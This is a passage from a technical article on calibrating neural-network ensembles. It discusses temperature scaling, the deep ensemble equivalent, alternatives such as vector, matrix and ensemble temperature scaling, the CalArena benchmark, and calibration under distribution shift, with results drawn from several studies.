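| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 20.6% | 19.4% |

With five networks, the crops made the predictions worse even after temperature scaling. A random crop can leave out much of the object, and five crops may be too few to make up for that. With fifty networks, the crops lowered the calibrated NLL by 0.049, almost three times the reduction from increasing the ensemble from ten networks to fifty without crops.

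The raw log-likelihood fell because ImageNet's usual random crops are severe. Milder crops left the ensemble well calibrated without temperature scaling, and Ashukha and colleagues recommend them to people who can't fit a temperature. Once a temperature is fitted, the severe crops can work much better. Anyone who planned to recalibrate would therefore have chosen the wrong crop strength by comparing raw log-likelihoods.

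### How many independent networks is a method worth?

An improvement of 0.02 in log-likelihood may be large on one dataset and trivial on another. To get a common scale, Ashukha and colleagues asked how many independently trained networks one would need to match a given method. They call the answer the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE). For a method with $k$ members it is

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}(k)\,\}$$

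where $\text{CLL}(k)$ is the method's calibrated log-likelihood and $\text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l)$ is that of $l$ independently trained networks. Interpolating between whole numbers of networks allows fractional values. On ImageNet, for example, ten snapshots from one training run had a calibrated NLL of 0.843. A single network had 0.935 and five independent ones had 0.823. The snapshots' DEE was 3.2, so they were worth about three separate networks.

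Without fitted temperatures this scale would be hard to interpret, because a method could gain or lose several "networks" through its overall confidence alone.

The comparison needed a great deal of training. Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 independent networks for each of four architectures on each CIFAR dataset, and 50 on ImageNet. Besides the methods already described, they included two that collect copies of the weights during training. Fast geometric ensembling starts from a trained network and saves copies during very short cycles of the learning rate. Cyclical SGLD resembles a snapshot ensemble but adds random noise to the training steps and saves several copies per cycle. Some of the results:

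| Method | CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet, 100 members | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, 100 members | ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet, 50 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclical SGLD | 12.2 | 18.8 | – |
| Snapshot ensemble | 6.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 4.7 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 3.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Dropout | – | 1.5 | – |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

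Averaging a hundred predictions thus often did no better than averaging a handful from separate networks, and for the last three methods it only matched one or two. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that networks sampled around the end of one training run mostly make the same predictions. The methods that did best move between different solutions during training.

The one exception was a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where 100 snapshots matched the best result of the independent networks, giving a DEE of 100. The DEE depends on how well the independent networks are trained, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that these had not trained for long enough.

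A method with a low DEE can still be useful. On the CIFAR datasets, the methods that save copies during training matched the quality of independent networks with two to five times less training, but needed up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction. Test-time augmentation, which here meant averaging one ImageNet network's predictions over 50 random crops, gave a calibrated NLL of 0.805, the same as ten separate networks each given the centre of the image. With the same 50 crops, variational inference also scored 0.805 and K-FAC Laplace 0.809, so neither improved on the ordinary network.

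### Forecasting El Niño

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) provides a more recent case from climate science. It describes ensembles of 100 networks trained on climate model simulations to forecast the state of the tropical Pacific. Each network uses three months of ocean temperature, heat content and wind to predict which of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, will hold in each of the following 24 months.

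Averaged over all 24 months, every ensemble outperformed each of its 100 networks. But for forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensembles had a worse NLL and Brier score than their best single network, even though they were more accurate. This combination is possible when predictions are averaged, but it is surprising.

The ensembles did worse because averaging nearly calibrated networks usually makes predictions underconfident, and these networks were already slightly underconfident at short range. The study then used separate simulations to fit temperatures for both the ensembles and the individual networks, and the ensembles' deficit disappeared. If only the ensembles had received a temperature, a sceptic could have attributed the improvement to the extra fitting.

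Each forecast range had its own temperature, so the temperatures were not strictly global. That seems reasonable here because the study also scores each range separately. The deficit also had a second cause, which was apparently that training one network for all 24 months at once had hurt its short-range forecasts. When the study trained separate ensembles of ten networks for single forecast ranges, the ensembles beat all their members on raw scores too, though they were still underconfident.

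### What recent comparisons do

Recent studies differ in how closely they follow the rule of fitting a temperature to each method before comparing them. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), which examines whether researchers select models too early, treats temperature scaling and ensembling as steps that come after training. It fits a temperature in both its single-model and ensemble settings.

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares ways of training a single network, not ensembles, but it reports the NLL both raw and after temperature scaling, so one can see how much the fit matters. It counts in how many of eleven settings its new method beats each rival:

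| Rival | Wins on raw NLL | Wins on fitted NLL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 11 | 11 |
| Label smoothing | 7 | 10 |
| Focal loss | 7 | 10 |
| MMCE, a loss with a calibration penalty | 8 | 8 |
| MDCA, another such loss | 10 | 9 |

The new method's advantage over ordinary training doesn't depend on fitting a temperature, but it looks clearly better than label smoothing and focal loss only after the fit. Both of those methods change a network's overall confidence, which may have improved their raw scores in a few settings. Fitting a temperature can make the same kind of change to any network. With only eleven settings, some of which share a dataset, a change of three wins is suggestive at best.

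Other comparisons report raw scores in their main results. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) compares dropout, an ensemble of five and a method related to cyclical SGLD at recognising 28 emotions in Reddit comments. Its main table gives raw values, with a Brier score (summed over classes) of 0.763 for the ensemble and 0.847 for the SGLD-like method when all methods were trained on majority labels. The paper analyses temperature scaling separately, and the table doesn't show how much of this gap would remain after fitting a temperature to each method.

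Inoshita and Ueno's data also raise a problem for the rule of fitting a temperature to each method, because several people labelled each comment and they often disagreed. They found that temperature scaling had opposite effects on calibration against the majority label and on how closely the predictions matched the spread of people's answers. The best temperature therefore depends on whether one wants to predict the majority's answer or how opinions divide.

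Researchers can also fit temperatures to the wrong predictions. Fredsgaard and Schmidt observe that people who recalibrate an ensemble often recalibrate each member separately. Each single network is then compared at its best temperature, but the ensemble isn't. A method counts as fitted only if its temperature is chosen for its final prediction.

### When the validation data are too easy

The rule assumes that the temperature fits the test data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. The paper compares six networks that classify brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. Asare fitted one temperature per network on validation images that the networks classified with 98–99% accuracy. Accuracy was only about 95% on the test images, which came from a different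 mix of sources.

| Network | Temperature | Test NLL, raw | Test NLL, fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.58 | 0.228 | 0.262 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.63 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.58 | 0.234 | 0.270 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.59 | 0.245 | 0.276 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.62 | 0.253 | 0.277 |

All the temperatures are below 1 because the networks were trained with label smoothing and were underconfident on the validation images. On the test images, the same temperatures made the networks too confident in their wrong predictions. The NLL rose for every network, and EfficientNetV2-M fell from first place to third. The ECE still improved for all six, because most predictions were correct and had been underconfident, so reporting only the ECE would have made the fit look like a success.

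Neither column gives the networks' calibrated log-likelihoods, because neither uses the best temperature for the test images. Splitting the test set, as Ashukha and colleagues did, would have provided that temperature. A hospital that has labels only for the easier images could not do this, so the fitted column is the realistic one for that hospital.

Asare also averaged the six networks after scaling each one, without fitting a further temperature to the average. The average had an NLL of 0.207, lower than any single network's in either column, so its lead doesn't depend on the harm the temperatures did to the single networks. Averaging probably offset some of that harm by lowering the confidence again.

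### Objections to the rule

Some methods produce well-calibrated probabilities without any labelled data beyond the training set, but scores computed after fitting a temperature don't reflect this advantage. It matters to people who have no labelled examples to spare, or whose inputs change faster than anyone can label them. In the example, they should choose the new classifier, with its NLL of 0.423, because the average can't reach 0.374 without a fitted temperature. Raw scores are the right ones for people who will use the raw probabilities. But they are weak evidence that one method of building ensembles is better than another, because fitting a temperature on a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to reverse the ranking.

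A second objection is that one temperature removes only part of the calibration error, so the score after fitting still mixes calibration with refinement. Suppose a classifier receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, like the original two, but leans towards label 1 and outputs 0.9 or 0.4 where it should output 0.8 or 0.2. Its raw NLL is 0.568. The best temperature, about 1.32, changes the outputs to 0.84 and 0.42 but lowers the NLL only to 0.560. Its signal is as good as that of the calibrated classifiers, whose NLL is 0.500, but it would still rank below them in a comparison at the best temperatures.

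More flexible corrections can do better than a single temperature. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that on image classification with several classes, the best method, structured matrix scaling, beat about 95% of its competitors in an average experiment. It computes each new logit from all the original ones, using $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes and penalties to limit overfitting. Plain matrix scaling has as many parameters but barely improved on a single temperature, because it overfitted. Ensembles could be compared after a more flexible correction, but the results would then depend partly on how well the correction suited each method. A single temperature can hardly overfit, and it never changes the predicted class.

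*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured this difference on 1,065 decisions by a model called Laya. It fitted several corrections separately to different groups of decisions, then compared the calibration error on the fitting data with the error on held-out data. For temperature scaling, the two errors were practically the same, with a difference of −0.001. The held-out error was higher by 0.043 for Platt scaling, 0.059 for histogram binning and 0.108 for isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function.

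The third objection is that fitting a temperature uses up labelled data. Fitting on one half of the test set and scoring only the other half would increase the standard error of the score by a factor of about 1.4. Repeating this with the halves swapped removes nearly all of that increase, because every case then gets a score. Fitting the temperature adds only about $1/(2n)$ to the expected NLL. The objection is stronger with only a few dozen labelled cases, because a classifier may get all of them right, and then it has no best temperature.

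Fitting on part of the test set and scoring on the rest is safe for a temperature, but not for every kind of fit. Asare also tried stacking, which trains a small model to combine the six networks' probabilities. When fitted on the validation images, the stacked model had a test NLL of 0.236. When fitted on four fifths of the test set and scored on the remaining fifth, in rotation, its NLL was 0.084 and its accuracy rose from 95.75% to 97.5%. The stacked model had learned how the test images differed from the training images, which it could not have done in ordinary use. A single temperature can exploit such differences much less, and it cannot raise the accuracy.

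### Reporting both scores

A paper can report both the raw and fitted scores, along with the fitted temperature, by adding one or two columns. The raw score shows what a user gets without labelled data, and the fitted score shows what the same user could get with some. The temperature shows whether the method was overconfident or underconfident. In the example, the average's temperature of 0.5 reveals underconfidence that neither score would show. Reporting both scores also exposes a bad fit. From the fitted scores for the brain scans alone, a reader could not have known that every network had a lower NLL before the correction.

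## Where one temperature is not enough

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises every confidence. This suits an ensemble that is underconfident nearly everywhere, but not a classifier that is overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others. Suppose a classifier with two classes has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 on half its cases, and a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7 on the rest. The temperature with the lowest NLL is 1.42:

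| | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident half | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Doubtful half | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

The fitted temperature nearly corrects the confident half but makes the doubtful half worse, because the confident half has larger differences between logits and so more weight in the fit. The NLL falls from 0.589 to 0.574, less than halfway to the 0.556 that perfect recalibration would give.

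The errors can also differ between kinds of input, as Rahaman and Thiery found within the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. For ensembles trained on 1,000 images, they measured how far each test image was from the nearest training image, using features that a separate network had learned without labels. Confidence fell with distance, but accuracy fell faster, so predictions were more overconfident (or less underconfident) on distant images than on near ones. This happened with every amount of mixup they tried. A temperature that is right for the average image therefore leaves predictions overconfident on distant images and underconfident on near ones.

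### A temperature for each range of confidence

Wu and Gales proposed grouping the predictions by confidence and fitting a separate temperature to each group. In the example above, a temperature of 1.58 for the more confident half and 0.48 for the less confident half would correct both. Each prediction still gets a single temperature, so its predicted class doesn't change.

They tried six regions on their CIFAR-100 ensembles of ten networks, applying the temperatures after averaging and choosing them by ECE on the validation set:

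| | ECE, one temperature | ECE, six | NLL, none | NLL, one | NLL, six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.974 | 1.929 | 1.928 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.670 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

The ECE improved for two of the four ensembles, but only the Wide ResNet's improvement is reasonably clear, because the ranges Wu and Gales give for the two methods overlap for the 100-layer DenseNet. The NLL hardly changed.

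Region temperatures also create jumps in confidence at the edges between regions. With two classes and a temperature of 0.5 below a confidence of 0.8 and 2 above it, a confidence of 0.79 becomes 0.93, while one of 0.81 becomes 0.67. This reverses the order of the two predictions, which matters to anyone who sends the least confident cases to an expert.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Faults confined to some classes need a correction that treats classes differently. For example, the classifier in the previous section outputs 0.9 or 0.4 instead of 0.8 or 0.2, and temperature scaling hardly improved its NLL of 0.568. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a factor and also adds a constant. Multiplying by 1.065 and subtracting 0.954 gives 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the NLL to 0.500.

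Vector scaling extends this to $K$ classes by giving each class its own multiplier and constant. Matrix scaling goes further and computes each new logit from all the old ones:

$$\text{vector: } \text{softmax}(a_k z_k + b_k), \qquad \text{matrix: } \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Matrix scaling can learn, for example, that a network gives too much probability to "dog" whenever "wolf" is also likely. Both methods can change the predicted class, which can raise or lower accuracy.

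The price is overfitting. Each further parameter adds roughly as much to the expected NLL as the temperature does, which is $1/(2n)$ for $n$ cases. With 100 classes and 5,000 validation images, this gives:

| | Parameters for K classes | With 100 classes | Approximate cost in NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 200 | 0.02 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 10,100 | 1.0 |

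The approximation breaks down when there are more parameters than images, but the last row still roughly indicates the risk of overfitting. A penalty of 0.02 is already larger than many differences between ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery found that both methods overfitted on their very small validation sets and did not significantly outperform a single temperature.

### Ensemble temperature scaling

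Despite its name, ensemble temperature scaling isn't a method for ensembles of classifiers. It takes one prediction $p$, which may or may not be an ensemble's average, and mixes three versions of it:

$$w_1\,S(p,T) + w_2\,p + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

A weighted average can combine the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so there are only three free parameters, the temperature and two of the weights. Minimising the NLL fits all three together.

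Unlike a single temperature, this mixture can correct errors in opposite directions. In the example at the start of this section, a temperature close to zero turns both 0.9 and 0.6 into almost 1. With equal weights, the mixture gives the required values of (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8 for the confident half and (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7 for the doubtful half.

### The CalArena benchmark

The widest test of these methods is CalArena, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues. Each of its 1,791 experiments takes the stored predictions of one model on one dataset, fits a recalibration method on the validation part and scores it on the test part:

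| Data | Classes | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables, older models | 2 | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| Tables, older models | 3 or more | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Tables, newer models | 2 | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Tables, newer models | 3 or more | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Images | 2 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| Images | 3 or more | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Berta and colleagues judge methods mainly by how much they lower the Brier score. They calculate the share of competitors each method beats in each experiment, then rank the methods by their average share. Leaving the predictions unchanged counts as one of the competitors.

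Structured matrix scaling came first on average over the three multiclass groups other than ImageNet. It uses the same formula as matrix scaling but penalises the constants, the diagonal of $W$ and the rest of $W$ separately. The strength of each penalty depends on the numbers of classes and validation cases. Structured vector scaling, which keeps only the diagonal and the constants, came second, and ordinary vector scaling came third.

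The average improvements on the 20 multiclass image experiments show how much is at stake. Negative numbers mean that the method did harm:

| | Brier score | NLL | ECE (points) | Accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.58 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.57 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.49 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| One temperature | 0.041 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 0 |
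| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | −0.051 | −0.17 | 6.7 | −10.9 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −7.63 | −4.2 | −4.4 |

A single temperature achieved about four fifths of the best method's improvement in the Brier score and nearly all of its improvement in ECE. Plain matrix scaling looks far worse in these averages than in the ranking, where it is close to a single temperature. A few very bad fits may explain the difference, because they can dominate an average, while the ranking counts every win equally. The uncertainty around the −0.101 is about as large as the number itself, which is consistent with this explanation.

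Berta and colleagues did not run the matrix methods on ImageNet because they would have needed about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling ranked first, beating nearly all its competitors in all eight experiments. It improved the Brier score more than plain temperature scaling did (0.0042 against 0.0032) but improved the NLL less (0.026 against 0.040). The smaller NLL improvement is odd because the method includes plain temperature scaling as a special case and its three parameters can hardly overfit. The software may not have found the best parameter values.

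With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logits and beta calibration performed best, each of which adds one or two parameters to the temperature. On the newer tabular models, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0025, compared with 0.0014 for a single temperature. The same models needed almost no correction on tasks with more than two classes. The best average improvement was 0.0003, and most methods made the predictions worse.

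Binning methods did well on ECE and badly on the Brier score. On the older models with two classes, histogram binning with equal-mass bins reduced ECE the most (by 2.4 points) but had the worst Brier score. On ImageNet, it lowered ECE by 2.8 points while accuracy fell by 74 points. The method recalibrates each class separately with ten bins, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, but its top bin holds 10% of them, so the frequency of the class in that bin can't exceed about 1%. A high-confidence image gets the same value as thousands of others, and on average it falls in the top bin of a hundred classes. The recalibrated predictions can therefore no longer pick out the right class, but ECE still falls because their low confidence matches their low accuracy.

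Almost 98% of the experiments use tabular data, so the image results come from only 41 experiments. Berta and colleagues ran every method at fixed settings and didn't include language models. Their criterion covers the probabilities of all classes, so the ranking of methods could differ for top-label calibration.

For the newer models for tabular data, they left out ensembles, though the older models include random forests, which average many decision trees. Much of what they found should still apply to averaged predictions, because a recalibration method receives only probabilities and labels. Fitting ten thousand parameters to a few thousand images is just as risky for an ensemble. The flexible methods could have a smaller advantage, since averaging mainly lowers confidence overall, which one temperature corrects well.

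### Rounded probabilities

No temperature can change the probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 that Brom and Weigang got from Jev. Jev rounds to two decimals, so any probability below 0.005 becomes 0. A class falls below that limit once its logit is only about 5.3 below the top one.

Storing probabilities in single precision, a common number format, does much less damage, because a probability becomes 0 only when its logit is about 100 below the top one. Berta and colleagues tested the effect by fitting temperatures separately to the original logits of image networks and to their stored probabilities. The Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal place. This is reassuring for ensembles, whose averaged predictions have no logits of their own.

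On ImageNet, vector scaling worked better with probabilities than with the original logits. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits does not change its probabilities, but vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a separate number, so the constant then changes some classes more than others.

When only rounded probabilities are available, the equal-probability part of ensemble temperature scaling can remove the zeros. With five options and a weight of 0.05 on that part, a prediction of 1.00 becomes 0.96 and each 0 becomes 0.01, so the NLL is finite. But all the answers rounded to 1.00 still share one confidence, so the correction can match their average accuracy but cannot show which of them are doubtful. It is better to average the ensemble members' unrounded probabilities and round only the result, if at all.

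### Too few validation cases

In the example with two classifiers, the best temperature for the average is 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.94 when the classifiers agree. If we estimated the temperature from 50 validation cases, a typical error would put that confidence anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.97. With 5,000 cases, the range shrinks to between 0.937 and 0.945. In 13% of validation sets with 50 cases, the classifiers would never both be wrong, so the NLL would have no minimum.

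A less accurate ensemble is safer to calibrate on a small validation set, because even a small set contains plenty of its mistakes. Fifty validation images were enough to improve Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-10 ensemble, which was right about 70% of the time. Across 100 different sets of fifty, the NLL had a standard deviation of only 0.012. The ECE averaged 3.3% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so fifty images were too few to calibrate the ensemble precisely. The fits by Fredsgaard and Schmidt that failed on 50 or 100 images were for a much more accurate ensemble.

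### When averaging helped more than a temperature

Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, judged temperature scaling less favourably. They used seven datasets of simulated structures. In six, a network predicts whether a column under pressure stays stable or which way it buckles, and in the seventh it predicts which pixels of a material will crack. They trained ten networks for each dataset and fitted temperatures on 1,000 validation samples.

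Averaging the ten networks lowered both the error and the ECE on all seven datasets. Temperature scaling had small and inconsistent effects, whether applied to single networks or to the ensemble. On the crack data, it made the ECE of single networks slightly worse, and scaling each network before averaging did much more harm.

The results are compatible with the earlier sections if the single networks were overconfident and averaging had already removed most of that overconfidence. Temperature scaling would then have had little left to correct, and ECE detects small corrections poorly. With ten bins and the 2,500 test columns of the buckling-direction datasets, noise alone can give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 1.5%. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues didn't report NLL or Brier scores, which might have shown a more consistent benefit.

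One temperature may be too crude for the crack data. Only 2.9% of the pixels are damaged, so the intact pixels largely determine the fit, and the resulting temperature can be wrong for the rare class. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also suspect the imbalance. They add that the validation samples might be better used for training, since more training data lowered the error and the ECE of their ensembles on the three datasets where they tested this.

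### When the data change

A temperature is fitted to one kind of data, and users often apply it to another. This is called distribution shift. Suppose the two classifiers in the example keep reporting 0.8 or 0.2, but their signals become less reliable. The temperature of 0.5 comes from the old data:

| How often each signal is right | ECE, each classifier | ECE, raw average | ECE, average at T = 0.5 | NLL, raw average | NLL, average at T = 0.5 |
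| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (old data) | 0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.374 |
| 75% | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| 70% | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.545 | 0.576 |
| 60% | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.129 | 0.671 | 0.808 |

The old temperature still improves calibration after a small change but worsens it after a larger one. The raw average stays better calibrated because the classifiers disagree more often as their signals get worse, which lowers its confidence without any labels. Because it was underconfident before the change, its accuracy can also fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident.

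*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) examined calibration under distribution shift, and Brom and Weigang cite it as evidence that a single temperature can fail there. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies as finding that ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration better than other methods did under such shift.

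A fitted temperature doesn't always fail, however. Rahaman and Thiery tested their ensemble trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup on images with added noise:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score (summed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single networks | 59.4% | 6.6% | 1.237 | 0.549 |
| Average | 64.6% | 15.1% | 1.145 | 0.511 |
| Average, then one temperature | 64.6% | 1.7% | 1.059 | 0.480 |

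They presumably fitted the temperature on clean images, as in their other experiments. It also worked on the noisy images because the raw average was about as underconfident on them as on the clean ones, where its ECE was 13.9%. By contrast, the temperatures fitted for the brain scans in the previous section raised the NLL on the test images.

Rahaman and Thiery also tested a CIFAR-10 ensemble on images from outside its ten classes. The median entropy of its predictions was higher for these images than for ordinary ones, by 0.359 before fitting a temperature and 0.521 after. The larger gap does not necessarily mean the two groups became easier to tell apart, since a temperature can stretch the scale of the entropies without separating them better.

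### Are ensembles especially robust?

Abe and colleagues questioned whether ensembles have any special protection against shift. They used 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and also built ensembles of four networks. They compared each one's score on the original test images with its score on images that came from another source or were artificially distorted. A single network's score on the original images largely predicts its score on the new ones. An ensemble with special protection would do better on the new images than a single network with the same original score.

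The ensembles followed the same pattern as single networks in error rate, NLL, Brier score and a calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it, and so did a single wider network. The usual ECE was not useful for this comparison, because a network's ECE on the original images was a poor predictor of its ECE on the new ones.

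They also tested the explanation that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images. The members did disagree more, but only as much as expected from their individual uncertainty. Among images where the members' average uncertainty was the same, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar sources. So disagreement doesn't provide a separate warning that the data have changed.

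This is consistent with the finding, confirmed by Abe and colleagues, that an ensemble does better than its own members under shift. Training a single network to match an ensemble can also be hard. But a good score on the original data does not guarantee calibration on new data, for an ensemble or a single network.

Brom and Weigang (2026) give a recent example with a single model, Jev. They chose a confidence threshold on requests in English so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be right. The same threshold met this target in only 8 of 51 other language versions, and missed it in English when the requests contained ordinary typing errors. Like a temperature, a threshold depends on a given confidence meaning the same thing on new data as on old. In their experiments with data that changed over time, choosing the threshold again on each new batch met the target most often when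 the model was getting worse.

One can refit a temperature in the same way, given some recent labelled cases. In the example, when the signals are right 70% of the time, the best temperature for the average is 0.82, which gives an NLL of 0.541. The raw average is almost as good, at 0.545, so most of the benefit comes from dropping the old temperature.
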